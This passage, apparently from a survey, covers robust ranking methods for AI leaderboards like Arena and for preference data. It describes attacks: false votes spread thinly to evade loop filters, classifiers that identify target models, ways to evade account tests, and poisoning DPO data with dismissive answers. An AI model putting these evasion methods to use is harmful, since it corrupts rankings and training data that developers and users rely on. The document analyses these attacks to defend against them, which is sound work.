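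The limit on corrupted pairs has to apply to each item separately, because a limit on their total share would protect much less. If all 427 models on a leaderboard have been compared with one another, there are 90,951 pairs. Corrupting half of one model's pairs, which is 213 pairs or 0.2% of the total, makes that model's score impossible to identify.

### Sparse links between groups

Random graphs resist corruption well because any split of the models into two groups has many compared pairs across it. Other graphs can be much weaker. One example has two groups of 50 models, with every pair inside each group compared and each model also compared with one partner in the other group. There are 2,500 compared pairs, but only 50 join the groups. An adversary who corrupts 25 of these, or 1% of all compared pairs, makes it impossible to tell how the groups compare, although no model has more than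 one corrupted pair out of its 50.

Real data often have such weak points. Agarwal and colleagues found cuts where a single corrupted pair breaks the condition in both GIF and YouTube, two datasets used in earlier ranking studies. Arena's graph is not random either. Models that were never on the site at the same time were never compared directly, so the comparison between them depends on models that overlapped with both. The one-quarter threshold therefore does not carry over to Arena, although the cut-majority condition applies to any graph.

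### Finding contradictions with cycles

Even when the true strengths are identifiable, finding them still requires a method. The filter that Agarwal and colleagues propose uses the fact that the odds around any closed loop of pairs multiply to 1, because each strength appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. In terms of scores, the gaps around a loop add up to zero.

If A beats B at odds of 2:1 and B beats C at 2:1, A's odds against C should be 4:1. Suppose they are 1:1 in the data instead. The product around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is then 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. At least one of the three results must be false, but we can't tell which from this loop alone.

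Other loops help narrow down which result is false. Suppose A also beats D at 2:1, and D beats C at 2:1. The loop through D also has a product of 4. The only pair in both loops is A and C, so one false result there would explain both contradictions, while any other explanation needs at least two false results.

A linear program applies this reasoning to the whole graph. It gives each pair a suspicion between 0 and 1 and looks for the smallest total suspicion that satisfies two rules:

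- Around every inconsistent loop, the suspicions add up to at least 1, because at least one of its pairs is corrupted.
- At each item, the suspicions add up to no more than a fixed small fraction of the item's pairs.

For n items with an average of d pairs each, that fraction is log d / (125 log n). The program considers loops of up to 4 + log n / log d pairs, then deletes every pair whose suspicion is at least log d / (5 log n). A standard ranking method then estimates the items' strengths from the remaining pairs.

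When the data cover every pair, d is almost equal to n, so the loops have up to five pairs and the cut-off is 0.2. Suppose a badly corrupted pair survived. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough clean pairs also survive to join its two items by a short path. This path and the corrupted pair form an inconsistent loop of at most five pairs, each with a suspicion below 0.2. Their suspicions add up to less than 1, which breaks the first rule, so no badly corrupted pair can survive. The filter may delete some clean pairs too, but never more than 4% of the pairs at any item.

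The fraction in the second rule is also the amount of corruption that the filter provably handles. It is at most 1/125, or 0.8% of the pairs at each item, far below the theoretical maximum of 25%. It is lower in sparser graphs, because the loops that expose a false result are longer and the suspicion spreads over more pairs. If corruption stays within this fraction and the clean win rates are exact, the filter recovers the strengths exactly. With a limited number of votes, its error scales as √(log n / L), the same rate that the best methods achieve on honest data.

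An earlier method has a much better proven limit when the data cover every pair. *Translation Synchronization via Truncated Least Squares* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017) shows how to recover positions on a line from reported differences between them. *Dynamic Ranking and Translation Synchronization* (2022) treats ranking as an instance of this problem, with scores as the positions. The 2017 method fits the positions by least squares, drops the pairs whose reported differences are furthest from the fit, and repeats with a tighter cut-off. It provably tolerates corruption of just under one sixth of the pairs at each item. The 2017 paper also gave the two-group argument for the 25% ceiling in this case, three years before the general theorem.

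Loop checks are useful outside ranking too. *Cycle-Sync* (2025) uses them to work out the positions of a set of cameras from pairwise measurements, some of which may be wrong.

### How the filter performed in tests

Agarwal and colleagues tested the filter with the attack from the five-item example. In the synthetic test, 50 items had random strengths, and each was compared with about eight others. The adversary split the items into two random halves and corrupted some of the pairs between them, using false strengths that gave one half only 2% of the total. The corruption rate ranged from 5% to 25% of an item's pairs, or from less than half a pair to two pairs per item. Agarwal and colleagues ran 50 trials at each rate, with exact win rates and with about 1,600 simulated votes per pair.

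The filter's error stayed roughly constant as corruption increased, until the rate was high enough for some false pairs to get through. The errors of two standard methods, including Hunter's algorithm for computing the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, grew steadily from the start. For a graph this sparse, the formula guarantees protection only up to 0.4% corruption, so the filter did much better in practice than its guarantee.

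The researchers needed human preference data without weak cuts, so they chose two small datasets with complete rankings, Sushi (16 items) and Irish (12 items). They kept a random 30% of the pairs, added false ones, and compared each method's output with a fit to the uncorrupted data. The filter again came close to the clean result, while the standard methods made large errors even at low corruption rates. This is encouraging because human preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so some honest loops will have products other than 1. But both datasets are much smaller than a leaderboard, and the proven running time grows with the sixth power of the average number of pairs per item, so doubling that number could make the computation take 64 times as long.

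### CURATRON's table of log-odds

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) looks at all the pairs at once instead of checking loops. It puts the results into a table with a row and a column for each answer to a prompt. The entry in row i and column j is the logarithm of the odds that i is preferred to j, which is θᵢ − θⱼ under the Bradley-Terry model.

Row i of such a table is θᵢ times a row of ones, minus the row (θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ). Every row is therefore a combination of the same two rows, which means the table has *rank* 2. False results on a few pairs usually raise the rank. The method assumes that the observed table is the sum of a rank-2 table and a sparse table of errors, which is zero almost everywhere, and tries to separate the two.

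The technique is called robust principal component analysis. Nguyen and colleagues use a version that alternates between finding the rank-2 table closest to the data and removing the largest remaining differences, which it treats as errors. It then converts the cleaned table back into win probabilities and ranks each answer by how many others it would beat. If some pairs have no results, a separate algorithm fills in the gaps first.

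Nguyen and colleagues claim in their abstract that recovery is possible even when the number of corrupted pairs per answer grows in proportion to n, the number of answers. But their guarantee allows each answer at most n/(1024μ²) corrupted pairs, where μ measures how unevenly the information is spread over the table and is never below 1. With fewer than 1,024 answers, this limit is below one, so no corrupted pairs are allowed. Under their printed formula for μ, the limit would stay below one for any number of answers, although that formula appears to overstate μ. Their theorem also requires hundreds of millions of votes on each pair, even for 15 answers.

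The proven limits are easiest to compare for a leaderboard on which all 427 models have met:

| | Corrupted pairs at each model | Out of 426 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for any method | 25% | 106 |
| Repeated least squares (Huang, Liang and colleagues) | just under 17% | 71 |
| Loop filter (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.8% | 3 |
| Low-rank table (Nguyen and colleagues) | under 0.1% | 0 |

### Tests on language-model answers

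The evidence for CURATRON is therefore experimental. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rank 15 answers to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then used the resulting scores to build a table of the 105 pairs. When they corrupted 10% of the pairs at random, the method restored the original table exactly. When another 10% were also missing, the error was about 1%.

The researchers then added 15 artificial bad answers, entered as losing to every real answer at the same odds. The method then restored the table exactly, even with 40% of the original pairs corrupted. This is consistent with the 25% ceiling, because random errors do not reinforce one another as an adversary's coordinated errors do. The additions also diluted the corruption, since the 42 false results made up less than 10% of the 435 pairs in the larger table. Strictly, the artificial entries fail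 the loop test, because a strong answer should beat a bad one at better odds than a weak answer does.

The results depend heavily on the kind of corruption. The June 2024 workshop version of *CURATRON* generated false results differently and reported an error of about 6% with 35% of the pairs corrupted and no artificial answers. Neither test used an attack like the one in the five-item example, which the method cannot detect because the table stays at rank 2.

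The most practical test measured how the data affected a model trained on it. Nguyen and colleagues took answers from 34 models to the 80 MT-Bench prompts and turned GPT-4's ratings into preference tables. An attacker added five dismissive answers to each prompt, such as refusals to spend time on the question, and altered enough results to move them to the top. The researchers used DPO to train a model with about 7 billion parameters on the original, corrupted and cleaned data. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to its own, with a correction for length.

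| Training data | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Cleaned | 10.84% | 1,718 |

Training on the corrupted data ruined the model, and cleaning the data prevented this. The model trained on the cleaned data did better than the one trained on the original data, but this is probably chance, since the cleaning was meant only to restore the original data and each result comes from a single training run.

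The test also favoured the method. The researchers built the tables from Bradley-Terry scores, so the clean data had exactly the structure the method looks for. The simulated collection system gave each new answer a provisional score near the average, and training used the top three answers as good examples and the lowest 21 as bad ones. The cleaning therefore only had to return the dismissive answers to the middle of the ranking.

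In ordinary preference data, a prompt often has only two answers and one label, so there are no loops to check. A single label also gives a win rate of 0% or 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite. Nguyen and colleagues used ratings because they could not find a public dataset with pairwise comparisons of many models' answers to each prompt. Their method suits developers who collect many answers per prompt and compare most of them with one another.

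Contradictions can also have honest causes. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and two groups of raters may want different things. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could mistake a minority's views for an attack, and suggest reviewing the entries it changes ("Raters with their own interests, and honest minorities").

### False votes spread over every pair

Leaderboards are not necessarily a better match for these methods, even though they have many votes on many pairs. The guarantees assume that most pairs are uncorrupted, and an attacker with relatively few votes can manipulate all of them.

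*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, an average of about 218 votes for each of the 8,256 possible pairs. If one vote on every pair were false, no pair would be strictly clean, even though less than 0.5% of all votes would be false.

An attacker who wants to promote one model needs even fewer. Suppose the target has won half of its 218 votes against each of the 128 other models, and the attacker adds five false wins to each pair. The target's win rate on each pair rises from 50% to 51.1%. Chance alone typically moves the win rate by about 3.4 percentage points on a pair with this many votes, so no single pair looks unusual. But the changes all favor the target, so together the 640 false votes raise its score by about 8 Elo points, nearly four times the score's standard error.

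Checking loops does not help because the false votes multiply the target's odds against every opponent by the same factor, about 1.05. Any loop through the target includes two of its pairs, so the factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels out. This attack works the same way as the five-item attack, but with a single model as the promoted group and a smaller shift.

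The same 640 votes placed on three pairs would be easy to notice. They would raise the target's odds on those pairs from even to about 3:1, while its other 125 pairs still showed an even match. The loop products would be far from 1, whereas with 218 honest votes on each of three evenly matched pairs, the product falls between about 0.6 and 1.6 by chance in 95% of cases. A filter can therefore force an attacker to spread false votes out. This hardly hinders an attacker on Arena, because the site's draw already spreads an outsider's votes over many opponents. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the 696 false votes that moved a model from second place to first were only five or six per opponent.

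Agarwal and colleagues prove that the filter needs to remove only the pairs whose win rates are badly wrong, because small errors on all the remaining pairs cause only a proportionally small error in the strengths. But even a small error can reverse the order of two models a few points apart. As Khosravi and Huo point out, the result limits the error in the estimated scores but not the chance that a published claim such as "model A leads model B" is false.

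The proof's margin for chance is also too wide for real leaderboards. It depends on the ratio of the strongest item's strength to the weakest's. With 129 models and a ratio of ten to one (400 Elo points), a loop of three pairs cannot count as inconsistent, whatever its product, until each pair has about 14,700 votes. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B, one of the most heavily compared pairs in the Arena data, had 14,858 votes. An operator could use a narrower margin based on ordinary statistics, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

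These filters are more useful when corruption is concentrated on particular pairs, for example because a developer assigned each pair to one contractor or a software fault reversed some of the results. When false votes are spread thinly over every pair, they are hard to detect from the win rates. They may be easier to detect from the voting records of individual accounts, so methods such as *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) assume a limit on dishonest raters instead of corrupted pairs (see "Finding and removing dishonest raters").

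## Finding and removing dishonest raters

False votes that look normal on every pair of models can still stand out when a platform groups votes by account. An account that always prefers the same model has an odd voting record, even if its votes barely change any win rate. Platforms use these records to decide whose votes to drop. They also use simpler measures that make accounts and votes more expensive for an attacker.

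### What an attack costs

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up the cost of a campaign as follows:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the target

An action is a prompt or a vote. To recognise the target model, the attacker collects 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 30 models and trains a simple classifier on the words in them. This costs at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts tested. On a site with no defences, one account could do everything else almost for free, so the whole campaign would cost about $440.

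Arena already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how fast visitors could act, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when an answer named its model. An attacker might get around this last defence by asking the model to give its name in code. Arena's developers were adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA bot check when the paper appeared.

Each measure raises a different part of the attacker's cost. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or social media profile makes accounts more expensive, while most honest visitors already have one. A limit on actions per account forces the attacker to get more accounts. A bot check makes each action slightly more expensive, because solving services charge for each check. The platform can also ignore or give less weight to votes on prompts it has seen before, so the attacker needs a new prompt and a new classifier each time.

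The table applies these measures to two of the simulated campaigns from "How few false votes change a ranking".

| | Second place to first | Fifth place to first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 45,000 | 206,000 |
| False votes cast | 696 | 3,127 |
| Accounts needed at 100 prompts each | 450 | 2,060 |
| Classifiers, if every prompt must be new | $99,000 | $453,000 |
| Classifiers, if only prompts with votes must be new | $1,530 | $6,880 |

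The last two rows differ because the attacker abstains on most pairs. If the platform checks only the prompts that led to votes, the attacker can send the same prompt until the target appears, vote, and then switch to a new prompt. The rule is hard to get around only if the platform also keeps track of prompts that received no votes.

Even the higher figures are based on a separate classifier for each prompt. Min and colleagues trained one classifier on answers from 25 models to 4,000 prompts. On new prompts, it identified the right model 79% of the time and had it among its top five guesses 97% of the time. At the highest price that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, those 100,000 training answers would cost about $256. New prompts therefore do little to stop an attacker who has trained such a classifier. They do even less to stop the target model's own developer, who can add a hidden watermark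 to the model's answers or compare Arena's answers with its own logs.

### Testing one account's votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues also propose a statistical test for individual accounts. The platform uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to make each choice, then multiplies the probabilities of all the account's votes. It simulates many honest users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a voting record at least as unlikely.

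With a 1% threshold, the test could flag nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the data by chance, even if everyone were honest. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but would require more votes from each account, and the average user had cast only 3.5.

The test easily detected an attacker who always voted for the target and chose at random on other pairs. It did not detect an attacker who followed the public ranking on the other pairs. Such an account looks unusual only in the target's own battles. If honest users would choose the target half the time, seven straight votes for it have a probability of 0.8%, just low enough to flag the account. The target appears in about one in 65 pairs, so casting seven votes for it takes about 455 prompts. Keeping the expected number of false alarms among all 477,322 users below one would require 19 straight votes, or about 1,235 prompts.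 An account limited to 100 prompts would be shown the target only once or twice.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the public scores, so that an attacker who bases votes on them votes differently from honest users. More noise made attackers easier to detect, but it also moved models further from their true ranks, which makes the leaderboard less useful. Releasing voting data could also defeat this defense, since anyone with enough of the votes can estimate the true scores.

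### Defences that attackers got around

Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own simulated campaigns. The first discards an account's next 200 votes once the account has made the same choice too many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain in rank when the attacker abstained on pairs without the target, even with the limit set at 100 identical choices. Attackers can avoid it by voting at random on those pairs.

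The second, the test from Huang, Nasr and colleagues, detected random voting and the campaign that recalculates all the scores before each vote. But when the attacker running that campaign made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the campaign kept more than 85% of its gain in rank. A simpler campaign that uses only the published scores was hard to detect even without a disguise.

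The third defence ignores which account cast a vote, because an attacker may have many accounts. It discards a vote for a model if the opponent's chance of winning was above a set limit. The strongest campaign still raised its target by 10 places with the limit at 90%, and by six with the limit at 70%.

This filter also removes honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, a 70% limit discards every honest vote for the weaker model and keeps every vote for the stronger one, so new votes exaggerate the gap between them. A false vote between two evenly matched models always passes, even though such votes most easily change the order at the top.

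### What Arena discloses

Arena now gives less detail about its test than it once promised. In its policy of May 2024, LMSYS (2024) said that its method for identifying anomalous users was public so that others could reproduce the analysis. On September 17, 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The entry gives no formula, threshold or number of votes removed. It describes the target as arbitrary votes, a term that fits votes cast without reading better than votes carefully cast to promote one model.

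In January 2026, Arena began applying its checks for leaked model names and low-quality data more consistently, and reported that rankings barely changed. It also started removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video leaderboards. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Previously, other members of Arena's Discord server could vote too.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since Min and colleagues' attacker escaped detection by adapting to a known test. But because of it, outsiders cannot judge how well the filter works. Arena also tells visitors they may cast as many votes as they like, so any limit on voting speed is presumably loose enough that most visitors never notice it.

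### Estimating each rater's ability

A platform doesn't have to choose between counting all of a rater's votes and dropping them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, estimate an ability for each rater while fitting the model scores. With aₖ for the ability of rater k, the probability that this rater prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j for rater k) = σ(aₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ))

When two models' scores differ by 1, a rater with ability 1 chooses the better model 73% of the time, and a rater with ability 2 chooses it 88% of the time. If a rater's ability is 0, the scores do not affect their choices. A rater with ability −1 chooses the better model 27% of the time, so a rater with negative ability tends to vote against the consensus.

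The program searches for the scores and abilities that make the votes most probable. Each vote affects the two models' scores in proportion to aₖ(y − p), where aₖ is the rater's ability, y is the outcome, and p is the predicted probability. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses the same expression without aₖ. If a rater's ability is negative, their vote for a model lowers its score.

The formula alone is not enough to identify the honest raters, because reversing the sign of every score and every ability gives the same predictions but reverses the ranking. When Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without correcting for this, two runs gave one order and three gave the reverse. They therefore require the abilities to add up to 1, assuming that most raters vote responsibly.

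But this rule depends on the sum of the raters' abilities, not on how many raters are honest. Suppose all the score gaps are 1 and honest raters have ability 1. A dishonest rater who chooses the worse model in 98 votes out of 100 has an ability of about −3.9, because they are far more consistent than an honest rater. If just over a fifth of raters do this, their negative abilities outweigh the positive ones, and the best fit that obeys the rule is the reversed ranking.

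### How am-ELO performed in tests

Liu and colleagues used 33,000 Arena conversations from 2023, which came from about 13,000 internet addresses. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, since a rater's ability can't be estimated reliably from a few votes. This left 42 raters, 4,321 votes and 20 models. On the original votes, am-ELO predicted outcomes slightly better than a fit without rater abilities. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random win above a random loss, was 0.758, compared with 0.750 for the other fit.

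The researchers then altered the votes of up to half of the raters in four ways:

- **Flip:** every win becomes a loss.
- **Equal:** every vote becomes a tie.
- **Random:** every win becomes either a tie or a loss, with equal probability.
- **Mixed:** each vote gets one of the other three treatments at random.

For each kind of change, they compared the new ranking with the ranking from the original votes. Turning votes into ties hardly affected the order under any method. In the other three tests, am-ELO cut the share of model pairs that changed order to about 30% of what it was under the ordinary fit. Treating every rater with a negative ability as dishonest scored about 90% on a measure that penalises both missed dishonest raters and false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 0.005, about a fifth of the average ability, increased the score to as much as 95%.

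These are good results, but the altered raters were easy to detect. Even in the "random" test, none of the original wins were kept, so those raters still voted against the consensus. A rater who truly clicked at random, or who always voted for a tie, would have an ability near 0, which may be why the slightly higher cut-off worked better.

### Honest about every model but one

None of these tests included a rater who votes honestly except when one particular model appears. Suppose this target model appears in one of every 65 pairs, all score gaps are 1, and half of the target's opponents are stronger and half are weaker. A rater who always chooses the target then ends up with an ability about 2% below that of an honest rater, so the fit would give this rater's votes almost full weight.

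If the target is the strongest model, the rater's ability rises by about 2%. Honest raters sometimes prefer a weaker model's answer, but this rater never does in the target's battles, so their votes agree with the consensus more often than an honest rater's would. Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms could reward raters in proportion to their ability, which in this case would reward the rater for promoting the leading model.

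An attacker can also build up ability before casting false votes. A rater who follows the published order in 98 votes out of 100 has an ability of about 3.9, again with gaps of 1. If the other two votes are false, each pulls about five times as hard as the same false vote from an honest rater with ability 1. A cap on ability would limit this, but am-ELO has none.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one number per rater is a simple measure. Estimating a separate ability for each rater on each model could expose favouritism, but would require many votes from the same person on the same model. Raters on Arena rarely cast that many, though paid raters who label data for months might.

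### A random walk and the votes that break it

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, by Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, is about how to protect a ranking method called Rank Centrality when fewer than half of the raters are dishonest. The paper makes no assumption about how the dishonest raters vote. They may know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking method, and they may coordinate. Computer scientists call such participants *Byzantine*.

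Rank Centrality uses a random walk between items. At each step, the walker picks an item that has been compared with the current one and moves there with a probability equal to that item's share of the votes between the two. Otherwise, the walker stays put. In the long run, the walker spends more time at items that win more often.

If honest votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the walker's long-run time at each item is proportional to the item's strength. Suppose A has strength 3 and B has strength 1. The walker moves from B to A with probability 3/4 and from A to B with probability 1/4. In the long run, it spends three quarters of its time at A.

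Dishonest raters can erase an item's lead by always voting for the weaker item. If A's true odds against B are 2:1, honest raters choose A 67% of the time. When a quarter of the raters always choose B, A's share falls to 0.75 × 67%, or 50%, which erases its lead. At true odds of 3:1, erasing the lead takes a third of the raters. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the dishonest share stays the same. Datar and colleagues prove that for some true scores, a fixed share of reverse voters causes an error that does not shrink as the method gets more votes. The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

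### A median for every pattern of votes

The defence tests each item separately. First, k raters compare the item with all d of its partners in the comparison graph. The defence then searches for groups of raters whose answers are unusual in the same way.

Suppose an item has four partners. One possible pattern is that the item wins all four comparisons. Each rater gets a point for every vote that matches the pattern and loses a point for every vote that doesn't, so the scores range from −4 to 4. Honest raters' scores tend to cluster, while raters who always vote against the item score −4.

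Checking this pattern alone would miss raters who vote for the item over A and B but against it when it is compared with C and D. The item wins two of their comparisons and loses two, which may look normal. The pattern "beats A and B, loses to C and D" gives each of these raters a score of 4. The method therefore checks all 2ᵈ possible patterns.

For each pattern, the method marks raters whose scores are far from the median. Because more than half of the raters are honest, the median lies within the range of honest scores whatever the others do. If the method marks more raters than chance would explain, it drops their votes on this item. Otherwise it keeps them, since a few unusual raters can't do much damage. After checking every item, it runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

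A dishonest rater whose votes stay close to the median passes the test. Datar and colleagues accept this because they aim to limit the total distortion, and removing every suspicious rater would also discard useful votes.

The number of patterns doubles with each added partner, so an item with 40 partners has about 1.1 trillion. The faster version of the method divides the partners into groups of about log₂ n, where n is the number of items, and tests each group separately. On a leaderboard of 427 models, the 40 partners would form five groups of eight, with 256 patterns each, or 1,280 in total. The running time then grows only with the square of the number of items.

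### Results with looser thresholds

The thresholds in the proof are too cautious to use. Datar and colleagues calculate that the faster version would not remove anyone until there were about 10²¹ items, so on any real dataset it would give the same result as Rank Centrality. In their experiments, they marked raters who were much closer to the median and removed the marked raters when they made up at least 5% of those tested.

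The main experiment simulated 200 items with strengths drawn at random between 1 and 100 and compared each item with about half of the others. Each pair got 100 votes. The experiment tested four strategies for the dishonest raters, including reverse voting and following a random order they all shared.

Reverse voting damaged Rank Centrality's ranking most. When about 30% of raters were dishonest, that ranking was no closer to the truth than a random one. The new method ranked more accurately than Rank Centrality against all four strategies. The shared random order hurt the new method most, even though raters can use it without knowing the true scores. Against that strategy, the new method's error was still about half that of Rank Centrality at every share of dishonest raters.

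The researchers also used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and added dishonest raters who submitted false rankings. Their method had smaller errors in most cases, but the order of the sushi improved only a little, partly because five of the ten were almost equally popular. The comparison also favoured Rank Centrality, because the researchers used it to calculate the "true" strengths from the honest rankings.

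The looser thresholds therefore work against the four strategies tested, but there is no proof that they work in general. An attacker who knew the thresholds could try to stay just inside them, as Min and colleagues' attacker did with a different test, but none of the four strategies involved this.

### Why half is the limit

Once half of the raters are dishonest, no method can reliably recover the true scores in every case, for the same reason as when half of the pairs on a cut are corrupted. Suppose 50 of 100 raters vote as if A were stronger than B at odds of 2:1, and the other 50 vote as if B were stronger at the same odds. The votes are the same whichever group is honest, so no method can be right more than half the time in both cases.

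If more than half the raters are dishonest, the extra ones can vote honestly, which brings the problem back to an even split. Datar and colleagues state the result as a limit on methods that must work for all true scores. This condition is needed because a method that always gave the same ranking would be right whenever that ranking was true. A platform can get past the limit if it has other information, such as a few raters it knows to be honest, because the two groups are then no longer interchangeable.

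Datar and colleagues prove that their method works for any dishonest share below one half, so in this sense no method could tolerate more. Their guarantee for the faster version is that, with high probability,

relative error ≤ 480 · b^(5/2) · max( log n / k, √(log log n / log n) )

Here b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, n is the number of items and k is the number of raters on each pair. The relative error is the length of the vector of errors divided by the length of the vector of true strengths.

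If the strengths differ at most twofold, a range of about 120 Elo points, then b is 2 and the constant 480 · b^(5/2) is about 2,700. For 427 models, the second term in the maximum is 0.55, so the guaranteed limit on the error is about 1,480 even with unlimited raters. Ignoring every vote and giving all models equal strength would produce an error of at most 0.33. The guarantee would reach that level only if the number of models had about 600 million digits.

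The theorem shows that the error disappears as the number of items grows, provided that each pair has enough raters, but it gives no useful protection to a leaderboard of any realistic size. It also requires more than 870 raters on every compared pair when there are 427 models and a quarter of the raters are dishonest.

### Raters who choose where to vote

The guarantee also assumes that the platform assigns raters to pairs before it collects any votes. Random assignment spreads dishonest raters about evenly, so if they make up 1% of all raters, they are unlikely to dominate any one item.

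This protection disappears if raters can choose where to vote. Suppose 50 of 5,000 raters are dishonest and a particular pair has only 40 honest votes. If all 50 vote on that pair, they cast most of its votes despite being only 1% of all raters. Arena's visitors can do much the same by abstaining until the pair they want appears. Most visitors also vote too rarely to compare one model with all of its partners.

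A developer that pays raters can meet this condition more easily, because it can assign each rater a fixed set of comparisons and require an answer to every one. The median test therefore suits paid labelling better than an open website, as long as several raters judge the same pairs.

### One person with many accounts

All of these methods count accounts, but an attacker can create more than one, which is called a Sybil attack. If a site has 1,000 honest accounts and one person opens another 1,000, half of the accounts are dishonest, and the guarantee for Byzantine Spectral Ranking no longer applies.

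On a large site, an attacker may need far fewer than half of the users. If the 696 false votes that took a model to first place each came from a different account, those accounts would make up only 0.15% of the users in the data of Huang, Nasr and colleagues. One vote per account is too few for any test of individual records.

Ignoring accounts with few votes makes abilities easier to estimate, but it also lets an attacker control half of the remaining accounts with much less effort. When Liu and colleagues required at least 50 votes from each address, only 42 of the roughly 13,000 addresses in their data qualified. An attacker could match that number with 42 accounts that cast 50 votes each, or 2,100 votes in total.

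How much protection these filters give therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, named Sybil attacks as a concern and mentioned plans for optional logins. An optional login does little on its own, because an attacker can vote without one. Giving less weight to votes from visitors who had not logged in would help, but it would also reduce the influence of many honest visitors.

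Even strict identity checks can't exclude every dishonest rater. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough money could hire many real people to vote. Each would have a genuine account and could vote normally most of the time.

### Public votes without rater identities

Outside researchers cannot run these filters on Arena's recent public data. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from a public Arena dataset. The data gave the time, language and type of task for each vote but not the voter's identity, so the researchers treated each vote as a separate user, although one person might have cast several.

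Without a way to group votes by account, nobody can estimate a rater's ability, test a voting record or compare raters with a median. The 2023 dataset that Liu and colleagues used still had an identifier for each rater. Huang, Nasr and colleagues knew how many users had cast the votes in their simulation because they worked with Arena's developers.

In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the code and the fraction of the data that it releases. Outsiders can use these to check the score calculation and look for unusual win rates, but they cannot check whether a few people cast many of the votes. An earlier promise went further. From July 2025, LMArena said it would release every vote behind the public leaderboard, along with the models' names. Outsiders still could not have checked for this, because the promise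 did not cover the voters' identities or, presumably, the votes that the filters had already removed.

The filters in this section need only the models, the outcomes and a random number for each account. Arena could release those without the prompts, which would let outsiders test for dishonest accounts at much less risk to visitors' privacy. Caution is reasonable because an identifier that links all of a person's prompts could reveal who they are.

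## Certifying how many corrupted votes a ranking withstands

Outsiders can work out how much cheating a published result would withstand, even if they can't see which account cast which vote. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo keep every vote in the record, including suspicious ones. Beside each claim that one model is better than another, the platform publishes how many corrupted votes the claim can withstand. For example, Llama-3-70B is better than Llama-3-8B unless attackers inserted more than 2,056 of the votes comparing the two.

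The platform chooses an error level, usually 5%. If one model is no better than the other, the platform has at most a 5% chance of ever publishing a tolerance as large as the true number of corrupted votes. This holds however often people check the leaderboard, and even if the attacker reads every published tolerance before acting.

### Why bursts defeat ordinary tests

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% error rate if someone computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But people read leaderboards continuously, and each look is another chance to be misled by random variation. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and recomputed their possible ranks 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, even though none of the data were manipulated.

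An attacker can get by with fewer false votes by waiting for a lucky lead. Suppose two equally good models have met 1,000 times without ties. If each has won 500 times, the attacker needs about 64 inserted wins before the 95% interval excludes equal strength. But there is a one-in-six chance that luck has already put the attacker's model ahead by 32 votes or more after those 1,000 meetings. An attacker who waits for such a lead needs only about 31 false votes.

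Robust sequential tests stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly and some of the data are corrupted. They build on Peter Huber's 1965 test, which limits how much any one observation can count. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, developed a version that stays valid however often someone checks it. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, constructed intervals with the same property. Both methods need a corruption level ε, chosen in advance, which limits how far the probabilities for each new observation can differ from their honest values.

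This fits an attacker who scatters 100 false votes at random among 10,000, because each new vote then has only a 1% chance of being false. It does not fit an attacker who casts all 100 in a row, because each vote in that burst is certain to be a win, while an honest vote between equal models has a 50% chance of being one. To cover that difference, ε must be at least one half. But then even an unbroken run of wins is compatible with two equal models, so the test can never show that one is better.

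Leaderboard operators don't know ε. Instead of choosing a value for it, Khosravi and Huo calculate how many corrupted votes it would take to explain the result.

### Betting on one model

The calculation uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on model A in every comparison with model B. Each vote multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(W − ½)

where W is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and ½ if the two tie. The bet size λ is between 0 and 2. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

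If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped at 20 would end up with more than one unit on average, which is impossible with fair or unfavourable bets. This rule is called *Ville's inequality*. It means that a wealth of 20 units is evidence against a tie at the 5% level, no matter when someone checks.

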